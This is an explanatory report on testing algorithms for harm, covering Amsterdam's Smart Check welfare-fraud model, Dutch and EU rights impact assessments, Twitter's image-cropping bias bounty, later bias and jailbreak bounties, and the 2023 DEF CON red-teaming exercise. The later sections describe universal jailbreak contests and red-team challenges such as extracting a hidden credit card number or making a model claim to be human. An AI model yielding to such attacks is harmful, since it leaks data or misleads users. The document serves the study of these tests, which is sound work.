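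The council's criticism improved the model by leading the city to use fewer variables and drop some that could introduce bias, including age. But after six months the council stopped taking part, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model could find somewhat more than that, since the city was also looking for honest mistakes that might later leave people in debt. Still, the council's main objection, that the city would be treating every applicant as a suspect, would also apply if the rate were 10%.

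Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, advised the city informally and also opposed the model. He warned that correcting it for one group could leave biases against narrower groups, such as women with a migration background. Elected city councillors had little chance to object because they learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it.

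### The bias test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, and about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

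The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before deploying such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To say that a model is biased, someone has to choose which errors to compare. Lighthouse Reports published enough figures on the original model to show how much the choice matters:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
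|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the third row the model was unfair to Dutch applicants, because a flag against one of them was more often wrong. By the other rows it was unfair to non-Dutch applicants. The results can point in opposite directions because the groups differed in the underlying labels. The percentages imply that investigators considered about 60% of the non-Dutch cases worth investigating and 47% of the Dutch ones. Three quantities connect the last two rows: *b*, the share of a group's cases that deserve investigation; *w*, the share of flags that are wrong; and *d*, the share of deserving cases that the model catches. Then:

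chance of a wrong flag for someone with nothing to investigate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *w*/(1 − *w*) × *d*

If *b* differs between two groups and the model makes mistakes, the model can equalise both of the last two rows only by catching a smaller share of the cases that deserve investigation in the group where they are more common. If investigators were harsher on migrants in the past, *b* is biased, and so are the results calculated from it.

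Amsterdam chose to equalise the second row, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that an unjustified investigation hurts people and that every group should bear an equal part of this burden. The choice is defensible, but it was a value judgement that the city had to make before it could compute anything.

The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. They did the reverse among the remaining cases. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and suspicion, and the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

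But the correction substantially widened the gap in the third row, the reliability of a flag, and another gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city missed the second gap because it had not checked whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found it later by asking the city to run additional tests. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists relied on totals that officials computed, and officials could not exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results.

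### The live pilot

The pilot lasted about three months in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August.

The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The lopsided training sample is probably part of the explanation. A cut-off of 0.56 may suit data in which half the cases are suspect, but it will flag too many people in a population where few are. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

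The bias was harder to explain because it had reversed. The corrected model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports' account of the pilot gives no percentage for the nationality gap and no margin of error for either gap. The margin matters because there were so few applications. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points, with a margin of about 3 points either way, so it could be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be well outside the margin.

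It is also unclear how directly the model was compared with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both may be partly right, since the Algorithm Register describes an enforcement officer checking the model's labels. But if the officer saw the label first, the check was not an independent second opinion, and the finding that the model did no better than caseworkers relies on the caseworkers' earlier results.

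Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for about 12 more months. At the pilot's pace, that would have covered roughly four times as many applications and cut the margin of error by about half, but it would also have exposed thousands more applicants to a model that might be discriminating against them. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot would end. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm had "enormous bias".

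The project had cost an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times. The city's register entry for the model, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use but still includes the statement that the model treats groups more equally and selects cases better than staff do.

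### Which check found which problem

Measuring error rates could settle some objections to Smart Check, while others concerned behaviour that only a trial could reveal. The objection to profiling itself was about what a city has the right to do to its residents.

| Objection | What could settle it | Who or what raised it |
|---|---|---|
| The first model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often | Error rates by group | The city's bias test |
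| The corrected model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often | A trial on live applications | The pilot |
| The model led to more investigations without finding errors more reliably | A trial on live applications | The pilot |
| The model wrongly flagged parents more often | Error rates by group | Journalists, after the pilot |
| The city should not profile welfare applicants at all | A political decision | The Participation Council and de Zwart |

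A bias test covers only the groups that somebody thinks to compare, which is how the city missed the parents. De Zwart's worry about narrower groups is also about error rates, but in practice there is too little data to measure them. Dividing 1,600 applicants by gender, nationality, parenthood and three age bands gives 24 groups with an average of 67 people each, far too few to detect any but the largest gaps.

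The pilot revealed problems that the earlier test had missed, even though that test also used real applications. This is good evidence for running a limited trial before full deployment. However, a trial on live applicants can also do harm, because people the model wrongly flags may be investigated.

Even if the pilot had shown that the model was accurate and its errors fell evenly across groups, the Participation Council could still have objected that a city should not score people for suspicion because they asked for help. The city had received the council's objection in writing more than a year before the pilot, but its technical work could not resolve it. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, also criticized the existing system of caseworkers, which she said the council had always considered discriminatory.

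### How a rights impact assessment proceeds

The Netherlands has a procedure meant to deal with such objections, the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), which Utrecht University developed for the interior ministry in 2021. A team that includes a project leader, a lawyer and a data scientist works through the questions together and writes down its reasons. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, FRAIA does not score the answers.

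The version that existed during the Smart Check project is the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), in English translation. The team first states why it wants an algorithm, what problem the algorithm should solve and what legal basis there is. It then examines the data and the algorithm, including their quality, accuracy and possible bias, and after that how staff will use the output. The last part, on rights, has seven steps:

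1. Identify the rights that the algorithm affects, using a list that ranges from privacy and equal treatment to fair procedure.
2. Check whether a specific law already regulates the matter, such as data protection or equal treatment law.
3. Rate the interference as serious (red), medium (yellow) or light (green), depending on how close it comes to the core of the right.
4. State the objectives.
5. Judge whether the algorithm is likely to achieve them.
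6. Judge whether it is necessary, or whether something less intrusive would do.
7. Decide whether the objectives are weighty enough to justify the interference.

The colours are an ordinal score, but unlike with Canada's points, a good answer elsewhere cannot cancel a red rating, which raises the standard of proof for the later steps. The fifth step, whether the model achieves its purpose, is an empirical question. In the pilot, Smart Check caused more investigations without finding errors more reliably, so it should fail at that step regardless of anyone's view of profiling.

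The Participation Council's objection belongs to the last step. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations concedes that this step has no hard, objective criteria. Its invented example, which resembles Smart Check, is an algorithm that detects social security fraud but indirectly disadvantages people by national origin. The algorithm is suitable and, with safeguards, necessary, but it fails the last step because the stigma for a protected group outweighs the benefits. The ministry published this translation in March 2022, the same month the Participation Council asked Amsterdam to stop.

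Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register lists an IAMA among the main risk analyses, and de Zwart also mentions a human rights assessment among the tools the city used. But the entry links only to the data protection assessment, not the completed IAMA. Readers therefore cannot tell from the entry how the city rated the interference with equal treatment, or how it weighed catching errors against profiling every applicant. The city went ahead, so it presumably considered the balance acceptable.

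The second version of *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, is shorter than the first. It recommends that a group of four to seven people meet for two sessions of two hours, then for a final hour after a lawyer has researched the applicable law. If the algorithm's expected effectiveness does not justify the harm to rights, the team must rethink the plan. Otherwise it writes advice for the responsible politician or official, who decides whether to accept the remaining risks. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge that the final weighing can never be fully rational, because nobody can objectively compare interests as different as cost savings and privacy. They also warn that the procedure is hard to apply to general-purpose AI, partly because users usually cannot find out what data the supplier used for training.

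There is little evidence on how well the procedure works. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports lessons from trials that Utrecht University and a government IT team ran at 15 public bodies. Participants were often sceptical beforehand but came to value the discussion between legal, ethical and technical staff, according to *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten*, Privacy-Web's summary of the report. They also found the process time-consuming at times and some questions less relevant. Their approval is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the discussions identified the most important risks.

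### What Article 27 requires

Dutch public bodies use FRAIA voluntarily. The government recommends it and was considering in late 2025 whether to make rights assessments more binding for certain algorithms. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will make a rights impact assessment compulsory for some organisations that use high-risk AI systems (deployers), but not for the companies that build them. It covers public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, when they use AI for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, except in critical infrastructure. It also covers banks and insurers that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The Act lists evaluating eligibility for welfare as high-risk, so a new Smart Check would very probably need an assessment.

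Before first using the system, the deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will do so;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific harms that could befall them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The deployer must then notify the national market surveillance authority of the results. If a data protection impact assessment already covers some of the points, the deployer can build on it.

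Article 27 is less demanding than FRAIA. It does not require a deployer to measure error rates by group, run a pilot or decide whether its aims justify the harm. The Act's preamble suggests consulting the people affected, but Article 27 does not require it. Amsterdam did more than Article 27 requires and still had to withdraw its model. FRAIA also has a wider scope. ICTRecht's *AI in the public sector* explains that it covers any algorithm that may affect fundamental rights, including simple hand-written rules that do not count as AI. Digital Government, the Dutch government's news site on digital policy, presents the 2026 version of FRAIA as a way for public bodies to meet the EU duty, and the form marks the questions that correspond to Article 27.

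The duty was to take effect in August 2026, but amendments to the Act that year moved the obligations for these high-risk uses, including Article 27, to 2 December 2027. Until then, a city that builds a welfare model must still follow data protection and equal treatment law, but EU law does not oblige it to carry out the wider rights assessment. Meanwhile, in July 2026, the Netherlands' Digital Government announced a technical agreement, NTA 8047, with practical steps for managing bias in profiling algorithms, which is the part of the problem that can be measured.

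### What practitioners report

Few professionals have much experience with rights assessments yet. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries between February and April 2025 for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (October 2026). Only five said they had done a fundamental rights impact assessment, and two of those had used the Dutch procedure. Several complained about a lack of guidance or accepted methods, and one spoke of "assessment fatigue" as the number of forms grows.

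One participant, a senior researcher in Germany with more than 25 years of experience, said that measuring risks to human rights is "certainly even more difficult than for data protection". Other answers in the study make this one person's view plausible, because the professionals had trouble with data protection too. Some multiply likelihood by impact on scales from one to five. The same German researcher doubted that such scores are meaningfully precise, and an American consultant pointed out that harms and benefits fall on different people and so cannot be compared. Twelve of the 26 participants had no explicit criterion for deciding whether an assessment was good enough.

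Wairimu and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks and do not claim that the sample is representative. The participants were also privacy specialists, who may see rights assessments as an extension of their usual work. But their answers about consultation suggest that Amsterdam's meetings with the Participation Council were unusual. Of the 21 who discussed involving the people whose data an organisation processes, 11 said it happens rarely or never. One auditor in Poland had never done it, because clients saw no reason to.

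## Twitter's 2021 bias bounty and the bounties that followed

A bias bounty invites many outsiders to examine a system, hoping that some will think of a comparison its owner missed, as Lighthouse Reports did with parents in Amsterdam. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) proposed bounties for bias and safety. In 2021 Twitter held the technology industry's first bias bounty, on the model that cropped its users' photos.

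### From security flaws to unfair behaviour

A company that runs a security bounty first publishes its rules. Under GitHub's *Rules of Engagement*, researchers may test only sites that the code-hosting company operates itself, and research done within the rules has legal protection, known as a safe harbour. X (formerly Twitter) does not pay for reports of spam or physical attacks on its data centres. A researcher who finds a flaw sends the company a private report with the steps to reproduce it. Staff repeat the steps, check whether anyone has already reported the flaw, and rate its severity. HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for other organisations, advises them to start from a standard scale such as the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and adjust the reward if the business impact differs from the score. The company then pays the researcher and repairs the flaw. The researcher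 normally keeps the flaw private until it is repaired.

Repeating the steps in a report is less conclusive for a bias than for a security flaw, because "different people have different definitions of fairness", as Kyra Yee, a research engineer on Twitter's ethics team, said in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021). Severity is also harder to rate, because a crop that annoys one person may insult another who is used to being left out of pictures. Engineers can often fix a security flaw by changing code, but a bias learned from training data may require new data and retraining, or the company may have to withdraw the model.

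### What Twitter had already measured

From January 2018, Twitter cropped photos using a model that predicts saliency, meaning how likely people are to look at each part of an image. The model had learned from recordings of people's eye movements. The software placed the crop around the point with the highest score. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted that the crops favoured Madland's white face over a Black colleague's, and thousands of users began running their own experiments.

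Twitter's researchers then measured the problem in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They sorted photos of celebrities into four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each pair of groups, they drew one photo at random from each, joined the two side by side, and recorded which person had the point the model rated most salient. They repeated this 10,000 times per pair. A model that favoured neither group would pick each about half the time, but this one picked white women over Black men 63.5% of the time, plus or minus one percentage point. In general it favoured women over men and, to a smaller degree, white people over Black people.

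The measurements are precise and repeatable, but they depend on how the researchers arranged the photos. When they scored each photo separately and then compared the highest scores, which seemed to test the same thing, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. Yee and colleagues suspect that contrast is part of the reason, because light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in most of the photos.

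They also checked a complaint that the model cropped to women's bodies instead of their faces, a pattern known as the male gaze. In a sample of 100 photos of each gender, at most three crops missed the head, usually because the model had picked out a number on a sports jersey or a badge. They called this check preliminary.

Yee and colleagues concluded that fairness metrics alone could not capture the harm, because even a model that cropped every group equally often would give people no say in how they appear. The researchers recommended that Twitter stop cropping by saliency. In May 2021 the company started showing standard photos uncropped on phones, so it had made its main decision about the model before the contest began.

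### How the contest scored harm

The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021. Twitter (2021) gave entrants the saliency model and the code that turns its output into a crop, and asked for assessments that were both quantitative and qualitative. The ethics team had about four weeks to plan the contest and, once it closed, less than 48 hours to grade more than 30 entries. Three of the four judges came from outside the company, and the fourth was Twitter's head of security.

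Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, said the scoring rubric was the hardest part. In Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021), Chowdhury says the team found very little earlier work that itemized harms and assigned each a value. The rubric gave base points for each type of harm, such as stereotyping or erasure, and multiplied them by factors that included the damage, the number of users affected, and how clearly the entrant documented the finding. It covered accidental harms, which follow from an ordinary photo, and deliberate ones, which someone could cause with a specially designed image.

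One entrant published a self-assessment that shows the arithmetic. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, used photos of household objects from families around the world to test whether the crops favoured rich or poor homes. The model tended to pick the expensive version of small objects such as soap or spices, but the cheaper version of floors, walls and ceilings, perhaps because it was drawn to clutter. Verő claimed 20 points for stereotyping, 15 for erasure, 20 for under-representation and 8 for harm to reputation, then applied factors for damage, affected users, likelihood, justification and clarity:

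(20 + 15 + 20 + 8) × (1.2 + 1.3 + 1.3 + 1.0 + 1.5) = 63 × 6.3 = 396.9

The result is an ordinal score like Canada's, despite its four significant figures, and it depends heavily on the choice of weights. In this calculation, clarity (1.5) counts for more than damage (1.2). Claiming the 8-point harm to reputation adds about 50 points to the total. Because the factors are added together before they multiply anything, reducing the factor for affected users from 1.3 to 1.0 would lower the total by only 19 points. An entrant who wanted a high score would therefore do better to name another type of harm than to show that more people suffer from the first.

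Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the rubric but objected to the extra points for the number of people affected. Costanza-Chock told Tech Brew that the worst harms often fall on small groups, and that the rule would discourage entrants from studying, for example, bias against transgender people. If Verő applied the rubric correctly, the penalty was small, but it still worked against the contest's purpose, which was to find harms Twitter had overlooked.

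### What the entrants found

Twitter awarded $7,000 in five prizes.

| Prize | Amount | Entrant | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | Bogdan Kulynych | Higher scores for young, slim, light-skinned and feminine faces |
| Second | $1,000 | HALT AI | People with white hair, or in wheelchairs, more often cropped out |
| Third | $500 | Roya Pakzad | English text favoured over Arabic in memes |
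| Most innovative | $1,000 | Vincenzo di Cicco | Emoji with lighter skin favoured |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | Another entrant | A border around an image prevents cropping |

Kulynych, a graduate student at the Swiss university EPFL, generated realistic faces by computer and altered them to raise their saliency while changing little else. This avoids a weakness of Twitter's own test, in which two celebrities could differ in lighting, pose and clothing as well as race. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* reports that lightening the skin raised the saliency score in 37% of cases, making the face more stereotypically feminine did so in about a quarter, and making it younger did so in 18%. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the opposite change, such as darkening the skin, had the same effect.

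Kulynych admitted there had not been enough time for rigour, but thought this was partly a good thing. In The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021), Kulynych argues that a bounty can reveal a harm early, when the evidence only hints at it, so that harmful software doesn't stay in use for years while somebody collects proof. That is reasonable if the company treats a winning entry as a lead to follow up, not as a measurement.

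HALT AI used photos of several people together and looked at which of them the crop kept. Pakzad compared memes in the two scripts, and di Cicco compared emoji across skin tones. The border trick was more a workaround than a bias, though it gave users back some control over their pictures.

### What Twitter's metrics had missed

Twitter's researchers had measured race and gender, each in two categories. Twitter acknowledged in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that entrants had found harms to groups its earlier work did not address, including older people, people with disabilities, religious groups, veterans and people who write in non-Western languages. Most of these harms would have been easy to measure. Twitter could have run its own test on old and young faces, and Verő reused its method to compare rich and poor households instead of races.

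Twitter had already checked its model for the male gaze, meaning crops that focus on women's bodies, and found almost nothing. In *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane collected 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, standing in front of backdrops covered with logos. They found that 138 of the Twitter model's crops, or 41%, focused on the body. The share ranged from 19% at one Emmy awards ceremony to 79% at one ceremony for the ESPY sports awards. Google's cropping tool cut into the face in only three of the 336 photos, and Apple's saliency model, combined with Twitter's cropping rule, did so in none.

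Both results can be correct. Prabhu and colleagues chose the kind of photo in which users had noticed the problem, so their 41% rate does not apply to Twitter photos in general. They and Twitter's researchers agree that the problem arose because the model cropped toward text and logos. Yee and colleagues took this as a sign that the model might not encode a male gaze, but the result for the woman in the photo is the same whether a logo or her figure caused the crop. The metric failed here because the sample contained too few photos in which the harm occurs.

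### What became of the model and the team

After the contest, Twitter said it would continue to phase out saliency cropping and use the rubric in its internal risk assessments. It also concluded that the biases were in the core of the model and often came from the public eye-tracking data, which other companies may have used too. Kendra Clarke of the ethics team said at the award ceremony that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year".

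Chowdhury hoped to make the contest a permanent programme, but Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off almost the entire team in November.

### The Pentagon's bounties

The US Defense Department had run security bounties since 2016, and in January 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office opened one for bias. Entrants spent a month testing an open-source chatbot on fictional but plausible military tasks. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), the prize pot was $24,000, and the organisers used a legal definition of bias, namely a disproportionate impact on a class of people protected by federal law.

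The definition didn't prevent arguments. The first-prize winner, who blogs as securingdev, submitted 150 findings and describes the experience in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The chatbot discriminated against pregnant women, assumed that senior officers were men, and tended to recommend contractors whose chief executives were men with English names. The reviewers rejected a report that it described women as "likely" to be caretakers at home, because of the word "likely". They rejected others after checking with the client, which did not see the output as biased and gave no further explanation. Some accepted findings lost that status after securingdev asked for a higher priority rating.

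One of securingdev's tests shows why such disputes are hard to settle. The chatbot had to choose three people out of five, and it chose the same three ten times in a row. securingdev put the odds of this happening at random below 0.06%, but they are far lower. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so ten random choices would all match about once in a billion attempts. But this only shows that the chatbot was not choosing at random, and it could have chosen the same three every time because they had the best qualifications. To show bias, a tester has to swap the names or genders between the candidates and check whether the chatbot still picks the same names or genders. securingdev describes changing one factor at a time while holding the others constant, which is the right method, but doesn't say in the blog post how many of the 150 reports used it.

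DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) describes a military medicine exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran for the Pentagon. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts volunteered to test how three well-known language models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice, using fictional patients. The exercise produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. A spokesperson confirmed that some findings concerned demographics but shared little else and would not name the models.

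The Pentagon planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for testing future vendors. This is a sensible use of an open-ended search, because the clinicians supply the cases and evaluators can use a repeatable test to check whether the next model handles them better. However, hospitals outside the military that use the same three models learned almost nothing from the exercise.

### Bounties without a company behind them

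Other organisers tried to make bounties a regular event. Microsoft, Twitter and Oracle backed Bias Buccaneers, a follow-up to Twitter's contest, according to the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI). Bias Buccaneers planned at least two more bounties in 2023 and worked with AVID, an open database of flaws in AI models.

Humane Intelligence, which Chowdhury led until 2025, announced a series of ten bias bounties with support from Google.org. The first offered $10,000 in prizes for models that predict whether a prompt will draw a false, biased or misleading answer from a chatbot, using data from the public red-teaming event at DEF CON in 2023. Humane Intelligence's *Programs and services* describes later rounds on hidden extremist propaganda in images and on bias in environmental planning. Entrants in the first round built tools for detecting failures in general, whereas Twitter's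 entrants had looked for flaws in one company's product. Such a tool may be useful for longer than a single bug report, but nobody in particular has to act on it.

Funding for the bounties has been hard to sustain. Humane Intelligence closed its last self-hosted bounty in November 2025, and its *Our History & Milestones* says it is raising funds for future ones.

### Safety bounties at AI companies

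AI developers have begun to pay for a different kind of flaw, jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a range of such requests. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions in a biology safety test. Entrants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. That year Anthropic also offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of its safeguards against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

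These contests avoid most problems of definition because the company sets the forbidden questions in advance, so a judge only has to decide whether the model answered them. But their scope is narrow. An entrant who discovers that the model gives dangerous help with something outside the list cannot win with that finding, even though the flaw is serious.

Anthropic has published figures for two bounty rounds testing Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that screens a model's inputs and outputs. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break it for a reward of up to $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025 the company put a more usable version online for a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and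 Anthropic paid out $55,000. The first round's result therefore could not be assumed to apply to the more usable version, although the two rounds do not show that the second safeguard was weaker, because they tested different systems with different participants.

### Objections and reforms

A company that runs a bounty decides what outsiders may examine. Kayser-Bril, in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, calls the cropping model relatively unimportant and notes that anyone could already have tested it by posting photos from a dummy account. Opening the algorithm that ranks the timeline would have been much more important. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* describes research on the timeline that Twitter published later that year. The research found that the timeline amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of seven countries,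 but Twitter had again chosen the question. Kulynych adds that many harms follow from a product's design, such as a feed that spreads clickbait to keep people reading, and a company may not regard these harms as bugs.

The pay was also poor. The Verge's *After accusations, Twitter will pay hackers to find biases* reports a $7,700 reward for a flaw that let someone take over a Twitter account, which was more than the bias contest's whole prize fund. Chowdhury answered that people had been doing this work for years without any reward. That is true, but most of the contest's entrants, about 25 people, also got nothing. Security bounties have a similar problem. *Bounty Everything*, a report launched at Columbia University's institute for war and peace studies (SIWPS), draws on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts, and warns of the risks of relying on vulnerable workers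 to fix insecure systems.

The Algorithmic Justice League's 2022 study, *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, calls for fair pay and for recruiting community advocates as well as programmers. Bigger prizes alone would mostly attract more programmers, who may not be the people a biased system harms. Twitter reported that some of its successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning, so a contest can reach a wider group if its rules allow it.

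Bounty platforms usually let the company decide whether a report becomes public. *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (Smith, 2022) summarises the Algorithmic Justice League's recommendation that organisers guarantee some form of disclosure. The case for disclosure is strong when the flaw is a bias, because criminals gain little from learning that a model favours young faces, while the people it crops out can use the finding to argue for changing it. Secrecy is easier to defend for a working jailbreak that extracts help with weapons, but even then a company can publish how many people tried, for how long and how many succeeded, as Anthropic did.

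No bounty obliges a company to fix the problems entrants find. In security, customers and data-breach laws put pressure on firms to fix flaws. Kayser-Bril argues that this pressure is missing for bias because those affected are often not paying customers, and regulators lack the staff to investigate. The Algorithmic Justice League says organisations need internal "digestive systems" to rank reports and act on them. Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination* includes a more modest proposal, that organisers should state beforehand what they can change and by when. Entrants could then at least hold the company to those commitments.

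Researchers who find flaws outside a bounty have less protection, since testing a system without permission may breach its terms of use. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that AI companies accept reports on a broad range of flaws, not only security bugs, and extend legal safe harbour to people who investigate in good faith. Reports would follow a standard form, and a shared system would pass them on to other developers whose models might have the same flaw. Twitter's contest shows why sharing reports matters, because the eye-tracking data behind the biases found there was public and anyone could have trained on it.

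### What a count of findings can tell

The Pentagon's 800 findings are little guide to the models themselves, because the total depends on how many people looked, how hard they looked, and whether the organisers counted similar reports separately. The overlap between searchers' findings is more informative. If two groups keep finding the same flaws, there may not be many others of that kind, but if they rarely find the same ones, most are probably still undiscovered.

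Ecologists use this idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose two groups search a model independently. The first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 50, with 10 in common. The second group has found 10 of the first group's 40, or a quarter. If it has also found a quarter of all the flaws, then its 50 imply a total of 200:

estimated total = (first group's finds × second group's finds) / finds in common = (40 × 50) / 10 = 200

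Together the groups have found 40 + 50 − 10 = 80 different flaws, so about 120 remain unseen. This estimate is rough even under ideal conditions, because with only 10 flaws in common, the 95% range for the total runs from about 100 to 300.

The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is almost never true. Suppose a model has 100 easy flaws, of which each group finds half, and 900 hard ones, of which each group finds 1%. Each group will find about 59 flaws, and the two will have about 25 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 139, when the real number is 1,000. Nearly all the shared flaws are easy ones, and this overlap makes the search look much more complete than it is.

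Rare, severe failures are likely to be hard to find, because they may need specialist knowledge or an unusual series of steps. An estimate based on the overlap between groups' findings therefore misses the flaws that matter most in a catastrophic risk assessment. The estimate is also too low when the groups share methods or training, since they will then find the same flaws regardless of how many exist. It is too high if the groups divide the work between them.

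Bounties could supply better data for such estimates than they do now. In Twitter's contest, the first two prizewinners both found a bias against older people, and another entry, *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm*, found a preference for the Latin alphabet similar to the one that won Pakzad third prize. Twitter noticed that several entries had identified similar harms, but it didn't say how many. Security bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so others have a reason not to report it. An organiser who paid a small sum for duplicates would learn how often participants find the same flaws.

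## The public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON in 2023

In August 2023, two years after Twitter's contest, Rumman Chowdhury helped to organise a much larger exercise at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tried to get eight language models to produce unwanted output. Nobody had a validated metric for most of what they were looking for, such as defamation or contempt for a group of people. Testers also couldn't try every case, because a chatbot accepts any text as input.

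### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems. After the September 2001 attacks, the Pentagon set up formal red teams to challenge its own assumptions.

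A military red team may question a whole plan, including whether to go ahead with it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, describes three established families of methods: arguing for an alternative to the dominant view, simulating an attack or failure, and probing a real system for weaknesses. Red teams for generative AI mostly use a version of the third, typing prompts into a finished model to see what it produces. OpenAI had experts test its image generator DALL·E 2 this way in April 2022, and Anthropic reported on a red team of crowdworkers in August 2022. Majumdar and colleagues object that such testing comes too late to ask whether a problem needs AI at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council asked a similar question about Smart Check.

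### How the exercise worked

In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser traces the event to a demonstration at the previous DEF CON, where visitors learned how to break an image generator. AI Village, which hosts AI events at the convention, ran the 2023 exercise with the nonprofits SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. The White House announced it in May, and its science office helped design the challenges. Mislove (2023) explains in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the challenges drew on NIST's risk framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles.

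Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* names Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI as the models' developers, with Microsoft also taking part. The data company Scale AI built the testing platform, which hid the models' names. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, NVIDIA's model had extra protections, while at least one other model had few or none.

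Each participant had 50 minutes and could choose among 21 challenges. The organisers' slides of initial data, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, include the challenges' full wording. For example, participants could try to extract a hidden credit card number, or get a model to do a sum wrong, claim to be human, invent a landmark or call one group of people less valuable than another. For several of the misinformation challenges, the falsehood had to be checkable on Wikipedia. This made grading quicker but excluded errors about anything too obscure for Wikipedia.

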